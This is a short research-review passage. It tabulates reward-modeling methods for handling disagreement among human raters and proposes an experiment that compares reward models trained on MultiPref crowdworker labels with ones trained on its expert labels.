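| Weak preferences | Rank comparisons by agreement (Kaufmann and colleagues) | Real lay raters and experts, not compared by group |
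| Different preferences about the same answers | Predict a mean and a spread (Zhang and colleagues) | Real lay raters and experts, not compared by group |
| Different preferences between people | Infer what each rater wants (Poddar and colleagues) | Simulated users only |
| Criteria that change with the situation | Combine several reward functions (Yuan and colleagues) | Real crowdworkers, no expert group |

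All three methods tested on real lay and expert labels used MultiPref, and none of the tests compared what the model learned from each group's labels. Jha conjectures that reward models will inherit the disagreement between crowdworkers and experts, but measured only LLM judges.

MultiPref contains crowdworkers' and experts' labels for the same comparisons. A researcher could train one reward model on each group's labels, then test how well each model predicts new labels from both groups. Repeating the training with the group tags shuffled among raters would show how large a difference between the models to expect by chance.
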